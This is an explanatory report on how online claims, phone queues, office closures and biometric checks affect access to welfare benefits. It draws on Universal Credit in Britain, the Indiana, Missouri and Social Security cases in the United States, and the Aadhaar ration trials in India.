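The surge also exposed a flaw in the form. Submitting a claim automatically ended a person's tax credits, even if DWP then refused the claim, for example because the household had more than £16,000 in savings. Some people on tax credits didn't realise this. One self-employed family withdrew its claim within 48 hours and still went eight weeks without income. DWP then added a warning at the start of the form, and CPAG has since seen fewer such cases. One change to a web page could fix the problem for every future applicant, but DWP decided not to compensate people who had already lost their tax credits.

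### When a claim closes

The journal is also a claimant's main written link to DWP. When DWP refuses a claim or stops an award, it tells the person that the claim is "closed" and freezes the journal. Closure has no meaning in benefits law, but the freeze makes it harder to dispute the decision. A claimant must first ask DWP to look at the decision again, a step called mandatory reconsideration, and cannot do so through a frozen journal.

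Howes and Mears describe a man whose claim DWP had refused after wrongly deciding that he failed a residence test. He could still read his old messages but couldn't reply to them. When he phoned instead, he struggled to get through, and some of the return calls he waited for never came. He eventually won with help from a welfare rights adviser. If he had made a new claim instead, a new journal would have replaced the old one and he would have lost access to his earlier messages and decisions.

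Payment records could also disappear, because when DWP corrected a past award, the new statement overwrote the old one. One claimant compared this to a bank changing a statement after sending it. Claimants who hadn't saved a copy might be unable to show what DWP had originally told them.

The journal had let people claim quickly during the lockdown, but DWP also used it to request further evidence when it later rechecked claims from the start of the pandemic. Some people had since found work, left the benefit and stopped reading their journals, so they missed the requests. DWP treated their silence as proof that they had never been entitled and told them to repay thousands of pounds. Their journals were frozen, so they had no easy way to object. Howes and Mears argue that many of these decisions were unlawful, because failing to answer a message doesn't show that someone was ineligible.

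### People who did not move from older benefits

For several years, most people moved to Universal Credit because a change in their lives ended an older benefit or made them need a new one. The law didn't force them to apply, but in a 2020 judgment cited by the Child Poverty Action Group, the Court of Appeal said of the claimants in the case that "as a matter of practical reality they had no choice".

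In 2022 DWP sent notices to small numbers of people still on the older benefits, and from March 2023 it sent many more, at first mainly to households on tax credits. It gave recipients three months to claim Universal Credit and did not transfer them automatically. Those who missed the deadline, including any extension, lost their old benefit. *Universal Credit managed migration*, a guide from the benefits charity Turn2us, gives 31 March 2026 as the date the older benefits ended.

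DWP's *Completing the move to Universal Credit* (2026) counts 1.82 million households that received a notice from July 2022 onwards. Of these, 87% claimed Universal Credit. The other 13%, 241,064 households containing 360,030 people, did not claim and lost their old benefits. The process was almost complete by then, with about 1,100 people still going through it.

Most of the households that dropped out had been receiving tax credits and no other older benefit. Tax credits topped up the incomes of working people and families with children. DWP's *Evaluation of those invited to move to Universal Credit from tax credits* (2026) found that 195,000 of these 651,000 households, or 30%, did not claim. Subtracting these figures from the totals implies that about 46,000 of the other 1.17 million households, or roughly 4%, did not claim. Many of the others received benefits for people who were out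 of work, too ill to work or unable to pay their rent. People who relied most heavily on benefits were therefore much more likely to claim.

Claim rates within the tax credit group also suggest that the website was not the main obstacle. Award size was the strongest predictor of whether a household claimed. Households receiving £14,000 a year or more were over twice as likely to claim as those receiving up to £2,000, after allowing for other differences. Households with both a disabled adult and a disabled child had a claim rate of 85%, compared with 67% for households with no disabled member. If the website had been the main obstacle, the households with disabled members would more likely have had the lower rate, because people with health conditions found online claims harder in the 2018 survey.

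Some households probably no longer qualified, or had little to gain. When DWP surveyed people who had not claimed, 26% said they earned too much. But 28% didn't know whether they were eligible, and 19% had expected DWP to move them automatically. Some who decided not to claim because of their savings may have been mistaken about the rules, because the protection for people moving over could include temporarily ignoring savings.

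Others were put off by the process itself. Respondents could give several reasons, and 30% thought that claiming was too much effort, 25% did not want to visit a jobcentre and 12% had difficulties with the website. If the respondents were typical, about 23,000 households had difficulties with the website. Some interviewees had started the online form and found it overwhelming. Self-employed people expected trouble documenting incomes that changed from month to month, and some took requests for bank statements as a sign of mistrust. Several interviewees did not claim even though they were struggling financially.

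About 17,000 of the 195,000 households had joined Universal Credit by June 2025. Their old tax credits were typically worth £6,050 a year, almost the same as the median for the whole group, so many had gone without a substantial sum in the meantime. In a survey of 106 people who claimed after the deadline, 44% said they did so because they needed money. Late claimants could lose the protection against a fall in income that DWP offered to people who moved on time.

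Many of the 360,030 people had reasons for not claiming that were unrelated to the website, so the evidence does not support treating them all as victims of digital exclusion. Seventy percent of the non-claimants surveyed said they were unlikely to claim in future. But neither DWP's totals nor the survey answers show how many of those who lost their benefits were still entitled to support. The roughly 46,000 households outside the tax credit group deserve particular attention because many had little other income.

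## What happens when the staffed office or phone line is withdrawn?

Fewer people receive benefits when officials close an office or replace local staff with an overloaded phone line, and many of those who drop out are entitled to help. The best evidence comes from the United States, where economists have compared places that lost their local staff with places that still had them. Britain is a weaker test, because people who could not manage the Universal Credit form could usually still go to a jobcentre.

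### Indiana replaces its caseworkers

In 2006 Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, announced a plan to modernise the state's welfare system, which he said suffered from errors, fraud and very poor service. Officials worried that close relationships between caseworkers and claimants invited fraud, and one caseworker had helped members of a church congregation defraud the state of $62,000. But Indiana's error rates for food stamps were only slightly above the national average and lower than those in neighbouring Ohio and Michigan. That December the state gave IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion.

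*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes how a local caseworker used to look after a set list of families and guide each one through the application in person. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees then moved to IBM's call centres, where a computerised queue assigned tasks and callers reached a different person each time. People could now apply online or by phone, and the state still made the final decision on each case.

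Mistakes had much harsher consequences under the new system. Staff often treated an error on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the letter that followed did not say what the error was. IBM required electronic copies of all records, so claimants had to resubmit documents that the state already held on paper. A claim could be denied over one missing document, yet the call centres were losing track of documents. The number waiting for attention grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. When Indiana sued IBM, its complaint described a woman who lost her benefits after missing a phone interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer, even though she had called to explain.

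Indiana had planned to move all 92 counties to the new system. It switched 12 in October 2007, 27 in March 2008 and 20 that May. In January 2009 it halted the expansion because of the failures, leaving 59 counties on the new system and 33 on the old one. The state ended the contract that December and moved eligibility work back to local offices.

Wu and Meyer used the unfinished rollout as a natural experiment. Using difference-in-differences, they compared the change in enrolment in the automated counties with the change in the other counties over the same months. For example, if a recession raised enrolment by 20% in counties that kept their caseworkers but by only 2% in the automated ones, enrolment in the automated counties would have risen but would still be 15% lower than it would have been without automation (1.02 ÷ 1.20 = 0.85).

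This works only if the two groups of counties would have followed the same path without the change. The automated counties were poorer and more rural. However, after Wu and Meyer set aside the two most populous counties, which never switched, food stamp enrolment in the two groups had moved almost in parallel for 18 years. The researchers also had records on nearly 3 million recipients, which they linked to tax data. They estimated these effects one year after a county switched:

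| Programme | Fall in enrolment | Usual time between renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Food aid (SNAP, formerly food stamps) | 15% | 6 to 12 months |
| Cash aid for families with children (TANF) | 24% | 6 months, plus a report of every change in income |
| Health insurance (Medicaid) | 4% | 12 months |

The rate of new enrolment fell by a similar amount in all three programmes. Most of the difference between them came from enrolled people dropping out, and Wu and Meyer attribute much of it to how demanding each programme's renewals were. Four years after the state scrapped the system, Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the affected counties than in the others.

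Enrolment records do not show who was entitled, so some people who left may no longer have qualified. Indiana also changed several things at once: it outsourced and centralised the work, demanded new copies of documents and put poorly trained operators on the phones. A well-run call centre might have lost fewer people. The estimates therefore measure the effect of replacing caseworkers badly rather than the effect of phone and online service in general.

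### Closing Social Security offices

Closing Social Security offices was a simpler change. The Social Security Administration has about 1,230 field offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. A separate state office decides whether the applicant is disabled, so a closure removes help without changing the medical test. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) used 118 closures to compare areas whose nearest office had just closed with areas whose office would close several years later. Both groups eventually lost their office, which makes the comparison fairer than one with areas whose offices stayed open.

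Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10%, and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. The fall in applications lasted at least two years and was largest among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings before they applied.

In a typical postal area, the closures reduced applications by 3.3 and awards by 2.6 each quarter. Together with the percentages, these numbers imply that about half of all applications succeeded before the closures, but that nearly four in five of the missing ones would have. The second estimate is right only if people who still applied did as well as before. Some may have done worse, because field office staff also collect medical records for the examiner, and people applying without that help may send weaker evidence.

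The drive to the nearest open office grew by about 10 minutes, but Deshpande and Li attribute only 4% of the lost applications to the longer journey. They attribute 54% to congestion at neighbouring offices, where the average wait rose by 36%, and the remaining 42% to other difficulties of switching offices. Applications also fell in the areas around those neighbouring offices, even though residents there had not lost an office. Most contact with local offices is by phone, so a busier office is slower for callers as well as visitors.

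In March 2025 the agency announced that people would soon be unable to prove their identity by phone when claiming benefits or changing their bank details. Anyone who could not do so through an online account would have to visit an office. The agency said the change would prevent fraud, but groups representing older and disabled people objected. The agency first postponed the start and exempted claims for disability benefits and Medicare. In April it said that people could still make any type of claim by phone, and that only callers flagged by a fraud check would have to come in. The original rule for claims never took effect, so nobody can measure its effects. The office closures suggest that it would also have hurt people who had always applied in person, because they would have had to share the same staff with many more visitors.

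### How a queue can refuse people

When a phone line is overloaded, applicants can lose benefits without anyone deciding to refuse them. Suppose a line can handle 900 interviews a day, 1,000 new applicants call each day, and the rules treat a missed interview as a refusal. If nobody calls twice, 100 people a day lose their claims without an official looking at their income. A check of staff's work would not reveal this if they handled all 900 interviews correctly.

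People who need food will usually call again. Suppose each applicant calls once every working day until they get through or reach the deadline, 20 working days later, and staff answer callers at random. Calls build up until the line receives about 8,300 a day and staff answer only 11% of them. (For 90% of applicants to succeed within 20 tries, the chance of failing on any one day must be the twentieth root of 0.1, or about 0.89.) The average applicant makes eight calls instead of one. But staff still interview only 900 people a day, so 100 of every 1,000 applicants miss out. Calling back can change which applicants miss out, and it favours people with free time and unlimited phone minutes.

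Federal guidance on staffing food-aid call centres refers to a standard formula, Erlang-A, which assumes that callers who hang up never call back, so hang-ups shorten the queue. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) presents a fuller model, in which most of these callers try again within hours or days. People also call back if their interview leaves something unresolved, and successful applicants return months later to renew. The paper shows that an agency using the standard formula will hire too few staff.

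Renewals matter a great deal in this model. Let C be the number of successful interviews that staff can complete in a day, and r the average number of times a household renews before it leaves the programme. Each new applicant will eventually need 1 + r successful interviews, so the most new applicants the line can absorb in a day is:

C ÷ (1 + r)

In the long run, every applicant above that limit gives up for good. If the line completes 900 successful interviews a day and each household needs one to apply and three to renew, it can take only 225 new applicants a day. If officials doubled the time between renewals and households stayed on the benefit just as long, renewals per household would fall to 1.5 and the limit would rise to 360 without new staff.

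For this reason, Daw and colleagues suggest combining some hiring with shorter calls and less frequent renewals. They fitted the model to call-centre data from a Missouri court case. The data did not record repeat calls, so they inferred them from applicants' accounts and from how each day's call volume rose and fell with the volume one to two and seven to nine days earlier. The improvements they predict come from the model, not a trial.

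### The Missouri call centre in court

Missouri's food-aid applicants had to complete an interview, but the federal government had allowed the state to stop scheduling interviews, so applicants had to call in. In 2014 the state reprimanded the contractor then running its food-aid call centres because waits exceeded six minutes. By August 2022 the average wait was more than an hour and a half, according to the public radio station KCUR (2022).

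The May 2024 judgment in *Holmes v. Knodell*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, explains how the phone system turned people away. When the queue was full, the software estimated a new caller's wait and added two hours. If the total ran past closing time, it played a recording and ended the call. In the first half of 2023 the lines were open until 6 p.m., but the software routinely began cutting callers off by 2 p.m. It ended 64,053 calls to the interview line in July alone. Callers could book an appointment by phone only after they had entered the queue, so those who were cut off, and most needed an appointment, were never offered one. After 30 days the state's computer system automatically refused any application without an interview, however often the person had called.

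Mary Holmes, the lead plaintiff, had throat cancer and lung disease and no internet access. After three failed calls in January 2022, she paid a relative to drive her to a local office, where she handed in her application and asked for an interview. Staff there told her they were not doing interviews, although they had the same training as the call-centre staff. She resumed calling, and was once told that 692 people were ahead of her in the queue. KCUR (2022) reported that she ran out of prepaid phone minutes. The state refused her application that February, and interviewed and approved her only after she sued.

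During the case, lawyers gave the department the names of about three dozen other people who could not get an interview, and it promptly arranged one for each of them. Staff could evidently help people who could not get an interview through the system, but applicants without a lawyer had no way to ask for that help.

More than half of all refusals in July 2023 were for a missed interview. The judge ruled that Missouri had broken federal food-aid law, disability law and the constitutional right to due process, which requires a fair procedure before the state deprives people of something they are entitled to. Daw and colleagues knew of no earlier ruling that an operational system such as a call centre violated that right.

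The ruling did little to shorten the queue. In March 2025 callers to the interview line waited nearly 50 minutes on average, and one waited more than six hours. That May, in *Holmes v. Bax* (2025), the same court ordered the state to answer 90% of callers within 20 minutes and to refuse no more than 20% of applications because of missed interviews. The state also had to stop refusing people who had made reasonable attempts to be interviewed, such as calling more than once and being cut off. According to the order, 48.22% of applications were rejected solely because of a missed interview. That is probably a share of refusals rather than of all applications, since the earlier judgment gave a similar figure for refusals.

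In August 2026 a federal appeals court struck down the order. Shepherd (2026), writing for the court in *Holmes v. Bax*, agreed that Missouri had denied Holmes and another applicant due process, because people need food while they wait for a hearing after a refusal. But the court held that individuals could not sue under the parts of the food-aid law at issue, and that an order changing the system for every applicant in the state was too broad. It sent the case back to the judge to decide whether a narrower order was justified. People who are shut out by a queue may therefore win their own cases without the state having to fix the queue for others.

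On-demand phone interviews can work better than they did in Missouri. Daw and colleagues cite a Los Angeles experiment in which letting applicants call for an interview when it suited them raised approvals by 6%. Missouri's system used a similar idea, which suggests that its main problem was a lack of capacity, made worse by the automatic refusals.

### Do burdens screen out the people who need help least?

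Some economists argue that hassle can be useful. In a 1982 paper, Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser proposed that people who can earn more with their time will not bother to queue for a small benefit, which leaves more money for those who need it. Others reply that forms and deadlines demand concentration and confidence with paperwork, which people in the greatest difficulty may lack.

In some settings, experiments have supported the argument that the hassle of applying screens out people who need a benefit less. Deshpande and Li describe one in Indonesia, where researchers made households apply in person for a welfare programme that had previously enrolled people automatically. Better-off households were more likely to drop out. In an American experiment, help with food stamp applications brought in people who were healthier and qualified for smaller payments than the average recipient,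 so the burden of applying had apparently kept out people with less need.

Wu and Meyer found that the new applicants deterred by Indiana's automated system were less needy than average, while the people it removed at renewal had lower incomes, less education and more disabilities. They suggest that burdens push out both the least needy, who are more common among new applicants, and the neediest, who are more common among people renewing. An average for the whole programme would have hidden this difference.

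That explanation does not account for the office closures, which deterred poorer and less educated people from making a first application. The kind of burden may also matter. A disability claim involves long forms and medical records, so it takes skill with paperwork as well as time. A phone queue mainly takes time, which in theory should deter people with better-paid work. But a long wait on hold is also hard for someone who is ill or pays for the call by the minute, as Holmes's case shows.

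Many of the less needy people whom a burden deters are still poor. Households usually qualify for food aid only if their net income is below the federal poverty line. Turning away an entitled household just under that line is an exclusion error, even if the average recipient is needier afterwards.

Whether closing offices is worthwhile depends partly on who deserves help. Using the government's own standard of disability, Deshpande and Li estimated that the social costs of the closures were 5.4 times the benefits. The benefits exceeded the costs only in the extreme case where just the most severely disabled people counted as deserving. Legislators who hold that view could write it into the eligibility rules, which would apply to every claimant, whereas closing an office applies a stricter standard only to people who cannot manage without it.

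## What did biometric checks do to people collecting food rations in India?

Fingerprint checks at ration shops left most people in the Indian state of Jharkhand with about as much food as before, but nearly 300,000 people lost access to their rations, according to the best available estimate. The checks did not reduce theft by themselves. When the state later used the fingerprint records to cut the grain it sent to shops, theft fell, but at least another 1.2 million people received nothing in the first month.

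### How people collect a ration

India's government launched Aadhaar in 2009 to give every resident a unique number linked to a record of their fingerprints, irises and face. In *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022) count about 1.3 billion Aadhaar cards and 183 central government schemes that use them. For 8% of people, Aadhaar was their first identity document. About 330 million people regularly used it to collect food rations in 2019.

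Rations come through the Public Distribution System, India's largest welfare programme, which costs about 1% of GDP. Each household on the programme's list has a ration card and collects its food from a particular shop, one of more than 527,000. When Jharkhand introduced fingerprint checks, each family member was entitled to 5 kg of grain a month at 2 or 3 rupees a kilo, 80% to 90% below the market price. The licensed dealers who run the shops could therefore profit by selling the grain elsewhere. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) cites an estimate by the economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera that 42% of the grain did not reach households in 2011–12.

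Biometric checks can stop some kinds of theft but not others. They can expose "ghosts", which are cards in the names of people who do not exist, and they can stop someone from collecting the same ration twice. They cannot show whether a household is poor enough to qualify, and they cannot stop a dealer from recording a sale of 25 kg and handing over 20. Muralidharan and colleagues call ghost cards and double collection identity fraud, and they call the dealer's short measure quantity fraud.

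Before the reform, any family member named on the ration card could show it at the shop, and neighbours sometimes collected food for each other. Dealers wrote sales in paper ledgers that officials rarely audited. In August 2016 Jharkhand began giving dealers an electronic device with a fingerprint scanner. Each household first had to link at least one member's Aadhaar number to the ration card, a step called seeding. Dealers could not do this in the shop, so people went to special camps or government offices.

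To make a sale, the dealer typed in the number of the ration card, and the device listed the family members with a linked Aadhaar number. The dealer selected the person who had come, and that person placed a finger on the scanner. A collection could fail at five points:

1. Nobody in the household had linked an Aadhaar number. The device then listed no one, so the dealer had no one to select.
2. The family member with the linked number could not come. Someone who was ill or at work could no longer send a neighbour.
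3. The connection failed. In 81% of shops the device had to reach the central Aadhaar database for every sale. In another 15% it worked offline and stored the fingerprint without checking it, and in the rest it switched between the two.
4. The scanner did not recognise the finger. After three failed attempts, the person could ask for a one-time code by text message, but few people had a reliable phone number correctly linked to their Aadhaar record.
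5. The dealer had run out of grain or kept some back, even though the customer had passed the check.

A household that missed one month could collect that ration the next month, but it lost anything older. Dealers had no effective manual override.

### The Jharkhand trial

Muralidharan and colleagues worked with the state government to randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts, known as blocks, received the devices. They first excluded seven of the state's 24 districts, one because it already had the devices and six because they were introducing a related reform, and then drew ten at random from the remaining 17. Of the 132 blocks, 87 received devices from August 2016 and 45 waited until April or May 2017. An average block contained 73 shops and 96,000 people. Because the order was random, later differences between the two groups should reflect the devices rather than, say, how poor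 each area was.

The researchers chose three shops in each block and ten households from each shop's list, for a panel of 3,840 households. They tried to interview each household four times, once before the devices arrived and three times in 2017. They measured leakage, the food that the government sent to shops but that never reached households, by comparing government records with what households said they had received. They filed their analysis plan before they saw the results, which limited their freedom to pick out striking numbers afterwards.

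The state carried out the plan quickly. Between January and March 2017, about 91% of households in the early blocks said their dealer used the device, compared with about 6% in the late blocks.

The late blocks show how the system worked without fingerprint checks. The state sent food worth 579 rupees a month for each ration card, net of the price customers paid, and households received 463 rupees' worth, so leakage was 20%. In any given month, 15% of households got nothing. Few of these were ghosts, since the researchers found and interviewed 97% of the households on their list and confirmed that only about 1.5% did not exist. When they asked real households why they never collected, just 1% said they had not tried because they did not need the food. Identity fraud, the theft fingerprint checks are best suited to stop, was therefore already rare in Jharkhand.

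The devices made almost no difference to the value of the average household's ration, which fell by about one rupee a month, with a margin of error of 24 rupees either way. Leakage did not fall, and neither of two measures of food security changed. The effects were no worse where the phone signal was weak, although people had worried that the devices would fail in remote areas.

Collecting food did become more expensive. Households in the late blocks spent the equivalent of 41 rupees a month on fares and lost time, and the devices added about 7 rupees. A typical household made a wasted trip to the shop about once every eight months in the late blocks and about once every four months in the early blocks. The state also paid about 6 rupees a month per ration card to rent and maintain the devices.

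### Who received nothing

Households where nobody had linked an Aadhaar number before the trial began did much worse than average. Across all households, the share receiving no food in a given month was 2.4 percentage points higher in the early blocks than in the late blocks. Muralidharan and colleagues found that the share rose by 10 points among the 23% of households with no linked number. That equals 2.3 points across all households, almost the entire average rise.

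Households without a linked number lost food worth an average of 49 rupees a month, about an eighth of what similar households in the late blocks received. Averaged over every household in the trial, the loss was only about 11 rupees, well within the margin of error for the average ration. An official who looked only at that average would have concluded that the devices did no harm. The households without a linked number were also poorer and less educated than the others.

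The 10-point rise is much more certain than the 2.4-point overall average. Its standard error implies a likely range of about 5 to 15 points, while the range for the average runs from just below zero to about 5. Households with a linked number may also have suffered. The share of them receiving nothing rose by 2.3 points, though the trial could not distinguish this from chance. If that rise was real, the harm was more widespread than the overall average suggests.

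The estimate of nearly 300,000 people applies the 2.4-point rise to 12.3 million ration recipients. About half of them, 6.25 million, lived in the early blocks, where the calculation gives about 150,000 people denied food. The rest lived in seven districts where the state introduced the devices everywhere. The researchers had not surveyed these districts but had designed their sample to represent them. The estimate counts individuals, not households. It covers less than half of the state's 26 million recipients because it leaves out the late blocks and seven other districts that the researchers had set aside at the start. The uncertainty in the 2.4-point average also applies to the estimate.

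### When the state cut grain deliveries

Most of the exclusion came later, from a reform called reconciliation. Until then, the state sent each shop enough grain for every ration card on its list, no matter how much the dealer had handed out the month before. From July 2017, it used the devices' sales records to work out how much rice and wheat a dealer should still have in stock, and subtracted that amount from the next delivery.

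Suppose a shop receives 1,000 kg a month and the dealer hands out 850 kg. After eight months, the records show 1,200 kg left over, so the state sends nothing in the first month of reconciliation. If the grain is in the storeroom, the dealer can serve every customer from it. The state then sends 650 kg in the second month and 850 kg a month from then on, which is enough to keep serving everyone. But if the dealer has already sold the surplus, the shop has no grain for its customers in the first month.

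Jharkhand held dealers responsible for everything the devices had recorded since they arrived. Dealers in the early blocks had about eleven months of records and those in the late blocks only two, so the early blocks faced much larger cuts. Muralidharan and colleagues estimated these effects for the first month:

| | Early blocks | Late blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Average stock that dealers should have had | 7,715 kg | 3,346 kg |
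| Fall in value of rice and wheat sent to shops | 37% | 19% |
| Part of that fall that households bore | 34% | 22% |
| Rise in share of households receiving nothing | 13 points | 4.3 points |

The rest of the fall came from reduced leakage, so the policy did take money from corrupt dealers. But dealers passed part of their loss on to customers. In the early blocks, households bore about half of the total cut over the policy's four months. Across the 17 districts, between 1.2 million and 1.7 million more people received nothing in July 2017. The lower estimate applies if the unsurveyed districts resembled the late blocks, and the higher one if they resembled the early blocks. In either case, reconciliation caused at least four fifths of the exclusion that the researchers attribute to the two reforms.

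This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the fingerprint checks because reconciliation began everywhere at once, leaving no area for comparison. The researchers instead projected the trend from the previous six months and compared it with what happened. Two findings support their reading. Deliveries of sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile, showed no comparable drop. And because dealers were chosen at random to get devices early, the gap between the early and late blocks is good evidence that larger recorded stocks led to larger losses.

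The researchers used that gap to estimate what would have happened if the state had ignored past stocks. They calculated that leakage would have fallen by about 77% and households would have lost nothing. But only 15% of shops had recorded stocks worth less than a tenth of a month's supply, so the estimate extends a pattern from shops with large balances to the uncommon case of shops with almost none. It also assumes that having the device for longer mattered only because it produced a bigger balance.

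Reconciliation also gave customers a reason to approve false records with their fingerprints. The more grain a dealer recorded as sold, the more the state would send the next month, so a customer who insisted on an accurate record could end up with less to collect later. Although the devices had identified customers correctly, they recorded more grain than households told the researchers they had received.

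The policy was unpopular with both dealers and customers. The state suspended it after four months and brought it back the following year.

### The dispute over exclusion and cancelled cards

*Pain without Gain?*, a 2017 article by Drèze, Khera, Anmol Somanchi and Nazar Khalid, had already examined the fingerprint checks in Jharkhand. Like the trial, it found people making several trips to collect one ration. Khera argued separately that making Aadhaar compulsory for welfare "undermines the right to life". Newspapers had reported starvation deaths in households that lost their rations because they could not link an Aadhaar number. The trial cannot show what caused those deaths, because a survey of 3,840 households is far too small to measure such rare events, and they could occur even if average food security stayed stable.

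The trial supports the critics on the fingerprint checks alone. Muralidharan and colleagues accept that the checks caused at least some harm without any benefit. But they object to judging the checks alone, because they see them as preparation for reconciliation, which did reduce theft. Dealers seem to have expected this. In early 2017, before the state had cut any deliveries, dealers in the early blocks reported profits 18% lower than those in the late blocks. They also expected the bribe for a dealer's licence to be 72% lower, though only a minority were willing to answer that question. The researchers blame most of the exclusion on how the state managed the transition.

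The main disagreement is whether reducing theft required a fingerprint for every sale. Reconciliation needs reliable records of what each shop has sold, but the researchers acknowledge that the state could have authenticated those records in another way. They also suggest checking the list of recipients from time to time instead of at every sale, unless people need to collect from any shop in the country. With so few ghosts on the list, occasional checks would have caught most of the identity fraud in Jharkhand. This is a strong argument for the critics. The argument for the reform is that a dealer can easily falsify a paper ledger, and requiring a customer's fingerprint makes it harder to invent a sale to someone who never came.

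Supporters of Aadhaar could also point to a 2018 survey by the research company IDinsight, in which people who missed rations blamed other problems far more often than Aadhaar. Results from the late blocks fit this, because 15% of households there got nothing in a typical month without any fingerprint check. But unlike the trial, the survey didn't measure whether the devices increased the number of people who missed rations, which they can do even if dealers are the most common reason.

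Cancelling ration cards may have done more lasting harm than failed scans, because a household without a card cannot try again next month. Between October 2016 and May 2018, the state cancelled 144,161 cards, or 6% of the total, three times the share it had cancelled in the previous two years. That implies a total of about 2.4 million cards, so the figures probably cover only the ten trial districts. Officials cancelled 36% of cards without a linked Aadhaar number, compared with 2% of those with one.

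Cards without a linked number were more likely to be fake, so cancelling them removed some fraud. But 88% of the cancelled cards, about 127,000, belonged to real households, so the state could not treat the number of cancellations as a count of fakes. At the average household size in the trial, that is more than half a million people. The figure may include people who were no longer entitled to rations, because a real household can lose its card for a good reason, such as a rise in income. Muralidharan and colleagues call this analysis purely descriptive because officials did not cancel cards at random.

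Cancellations also make progress on linking ration cards to Aadhaar look better than it was. In the early blocks, the share of cards with a linked Aadhaar number rose from about 77% in May 2016 to 99.8% two years later. The researchers credit a determined effort by the state, and many households did link a number. But cancelling an unlinked card also raised the percentage, even if the family still needed food.

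### The slower introduction in Andhra Pradesh

The south-eastern state of Andhra Pradesh had earlier introduced biometric "Smartcards" to pay pensions and the wages of people on a rural public works programme. Muralidharan and colleagues also studied that reform, using a control group, and found that it reduced leakage. Government spending did not change, because the money previously lost to fraud now went to the people entitled to it. In Jharkhand, the government kept the savings from reconciliation, and the researchers found no measurable improvement in the service for households.

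Andhra Pradesh phased in the cards over several years. After two years, fewer than half of payments used biometric authentication, and staff made the rest by the old manual method. When a scan was not possible, they could take a fingerprint on paper or have a trusted local official confirm who the person was. Jharkhand made the fingerprint compulsory and reached 90% of households in about six months. In the researchers' surveys, 93% of people in Andhra Pradesh viewed the reform favourably, compared with 44% in Jharkhand.

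It is tempting to conclude that the slower pace and the manual overrides made the difference. Each trial is good evidence about its own state, but nobody randomised which state got which design, and the two reforms differed in other ways:

- Andhra Pradesh paid out cash, while Jharkhand's dealers handled grain that they could sell for a profit.
- Payments to people who did not exist or had not done the work were a large part of the fraud in Andhra Pradesh, so biometric checks had more to catch.
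- Jharkhand had a weaker administration, and ranked 17th out of 19 major states on an index of governance.

The pace and the overrides also came together, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. Both may have reflected a government that cared more about recipients than about savings, and such a government would probably have handled many other details well too. One state introduced biometric checks without harm, so harm is not inevitable, but this does not establish that another state would get the same result by copying one feature.

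A 2019 study in Krishna, a district of Andhra Pradesh, found few reports of people losing food rations because of Aadhaar. The researchers attributed this to there being several ways to override a failed check. The study is a closer match for Jharkhand because it concerns grain rather than cash, but it covers only one district and the explanation is the researchers' own judgement.

The best evidence for letting dealers override the fingerprint check comes from Jharkhand. The check mainly harmed households whose members did not appear on the device, and a dealer with a paper procedure could have served them while they fixed their Aadhaar link. The usual objection, that dealers would use an override to record fictitious sales, applies mainly to the reconciliation period, when recorded sales determined a shop's next delivery. The risk mattered much less in the first eleven months, when the state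 sent every shop a full supply regardless of recorded sales. In Andhra Pradesh, leakage fell even though staff still made more than half of the payments without a biometric check.

### Biometric checks in 2026

According to Kashmir Life's *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked*, the central government reports that 99.7% of ration cards are linked to an Aadhaar number and 99.8% of ration shops have a fingerprint device. Unlinked cards, the largest cause of exclusion in the first stage of the Jharkhand trial, should therefore be rare today. However, the 99.7% figure does not include families whose cards officials cancelled.

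Failed scans remain a problem, and officials have mostly responded by adding more kinds of scan. In one district, the food department introduced iris scanners at all 471 ration shops in June 2026 to help older people and labourers whose fingerprints no longer register. But the newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026) reports that anyone who has had a lens implanted since registering for Aadhaar must update their record before they can collect food with an iris scan. Older people are more likely to have had eye surgery, so some of the people the scanners were meant to help will fail this check too. The Hindi newspaper Jagran reports that officials in Kushinagar, a district in Uttar Pradesh, now let older cardholders use a code sent to their phone when both scans fail. The same fallback worked poorly in Jharkhand, where few people had a reliable phone number on their Aadhaar record.

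Around the start of October 2026, the agency that runs Aadhaar launched face authentication for ration distribution. The Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) says the aim is to prevent irregularities. A face scan could help people with worn fingerprints, but it doesn't help someone who is too ill to go to the shop or whose dealer hands over less than the full ration.

Whether people will have to scan their faces to collect rations seems to vary from place to place. In July 2026, Delhi's government was planning to require people to scan a QR code and their face before getting their rations, according to SamacharJagat's *Ration Card Rule* (2026). In Jammu and Kashmir, reports of a compulsory face scan caused enough confusion that the head of the food department responded. Kashmir Life's *Face Authentication Not Mandatory for Ration Collection in Jammu Kashmir, Govt Clarifies* quotes the official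 as saying that people could collect their rations without one. That assurance helps only if dealers know about it and will serve people who decline the scan.

The government has also extended biometric checks to cooking gas, which many Indian households buy in refillable cylinders. Since 1 October 2026, customers have had to authenticate with Aadhaar to buy refills at the subsidised price. The petroleum ministry wants to remove duplicate connections and stop businesses from using gas meant for homes. IANS reports in *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026) that people can complete the check when a cylinder is delivered, at a distributor's showroom or through a gas company's app. Customers who had already completed it do not have to repeat it. Anyone who declines can still buy gas, but at the market price.

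This design avoids some of the problems in Jharkhand. Customers who pass the check do not have to repeat it at every purchase, and the delivery worker can do it at the door. A household that fails loses a discount rather than the gas itself, though for a poor family the difference may be small. The case for checking identity is also stronger here than it was for rations. An earlier study by the economist Prabhat Barnwal found that paying the gas subsidy into Aadhaar-linked bank accounts reduced diversion to the black market by 15% to 19%, chiefly by removing fake accounts. However, Muralidharan and colleagues point out that Barnwal had no matching household survey, so some of the apparent saving may have come from real customers who lost their subsidy. The new check may also find fewer fake accounts, because the earlier reform had already removed many of them.

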